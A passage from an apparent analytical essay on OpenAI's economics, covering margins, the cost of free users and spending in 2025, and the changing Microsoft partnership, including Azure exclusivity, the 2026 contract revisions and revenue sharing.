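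The margin looks much worse with free users included. Sacra puts OpenAI's gross margin at 33% and the cost of running its models in 2025 at $8.4 billion. OpenAI's revenue that year was $13.07 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). If the margin on paying users was between 52% and 70%, serving them cost $3.9 billion to $6.3 billion. That leaves roughly $2 billion to $4.5 billion for serving free users, assuming the two sources count costs the same way. A large free audience, which is cheap for Google to serve, is expensive for OpenAI, and advertising has to cover that expense before it earns OpenAI any profit.

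Research and other spending left OpenAI with large losses. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, citing the *Financial Times*, reported total spending of $34 billion in 2025, or about $2.60 for every dollar of revenue. Whether this makes OpenAI a bad business depends on how long the research stays useful. Epoch AI compared the combined revenue and costs of everything OpenAI sold while GPT-5 was its main model. It pointed out that even a model that loses money can be a sensible investment, because it attracts customers and funding and the research behind it helps with the next model. Cage and hanbo's comparison with a retailer leaves out this benefit from research, since a shop learns little from unsold stock that would improve next year's goods.

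### Microsoft as backer, supplier and competitor

Cage and hanbo wrote about Microsoft only as a competitor for customers, and did not discuss its investment in OpenAI or OpenAI's dependence on its cloud. Microsoft resells OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure, and could offer a discount to companies that also bought other Azure services. Cage and hanbo wrote that OpenAI had responded by promising to build custom software for large customers. It had also hired about 20 "solutions architects" within a year to help companies install its products.

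Holmes and Liu, in *OpenAI’s Revenue Surprise; Nvidia Could Spark a Talent War with TSMC*, suggest that Azure did OpenAI little harm. Most people they had talked to assumed that Microsoft's reselling was critical to OpenAI's revenue, but it wasn't, because OpenAI was doing well selling subscriptions and model access directly. Twenty engineers can't explain that success, so the bundling was probably a smaller threat than the article implied.

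The two writers also noticed that OpenAI had a hardware team of fewer than ten people. It was led by Richard Ho, who had worked on Google's AI chips, and included specialists in cooling and power supply. They concluded that OpenAI was probably preparing to build its own data-centre clusters. OpenAI did move in that direction, but it first turned mainly to other suppliers. SemiAnalysis described 2025 as the year OpenAI diversified away from Microsoft, signing large contracts directly with Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon, Google and others.

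A new agreement with Microsoft in October 2025 made this easier. According to Sacra's *OpenAI diversifies cloud compute partners*, OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Azure services, about nineteen times its 2025 revenue, and Microsoft gave up its power to block OpenAI from taking new work to other clouds. Microsoft remained a shareholder, with a 27% stake after investing about $13 billion since 2019, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI flags reliance on Microsoft and compute as key risks*. OpenAI warned investors in an early 2026 document that Microsoft still provided "a substantial portion of our financing and compute".

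When OpenAI announced a partnership with Amazon in February 2026, it stressed that little would change. OpenAI said Microsoft would keep its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology, and Azure would remain the only cloud that could offer its "stateless" APIs, which process each request without retaining data from earlier ones. About two months later, on 27 April, OpenAI and Microsoft revised their contract again, ending Microsoft's exclusivity and allowing OpenAI to sell through any cloud. They also removed a clause that tied parts of the deal to OpenAI achieving AGI.

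OpenAI still has to share its revenue with Microsoft. *OpenAI's trillion-dollar question* (Mawson, 2026) put Microsoft's share at a fifth, which would be $8 billion a year on annualised revenue of $40 billion. Moving to other clouds doesn't avoid the payment, since OpenAI said in February that the arrangement had always covered revenue from partnerships with other providers. Sacra reports that the payments are now capped and end in 2030, when OpenAI expects $100 billion in advertising revenue.
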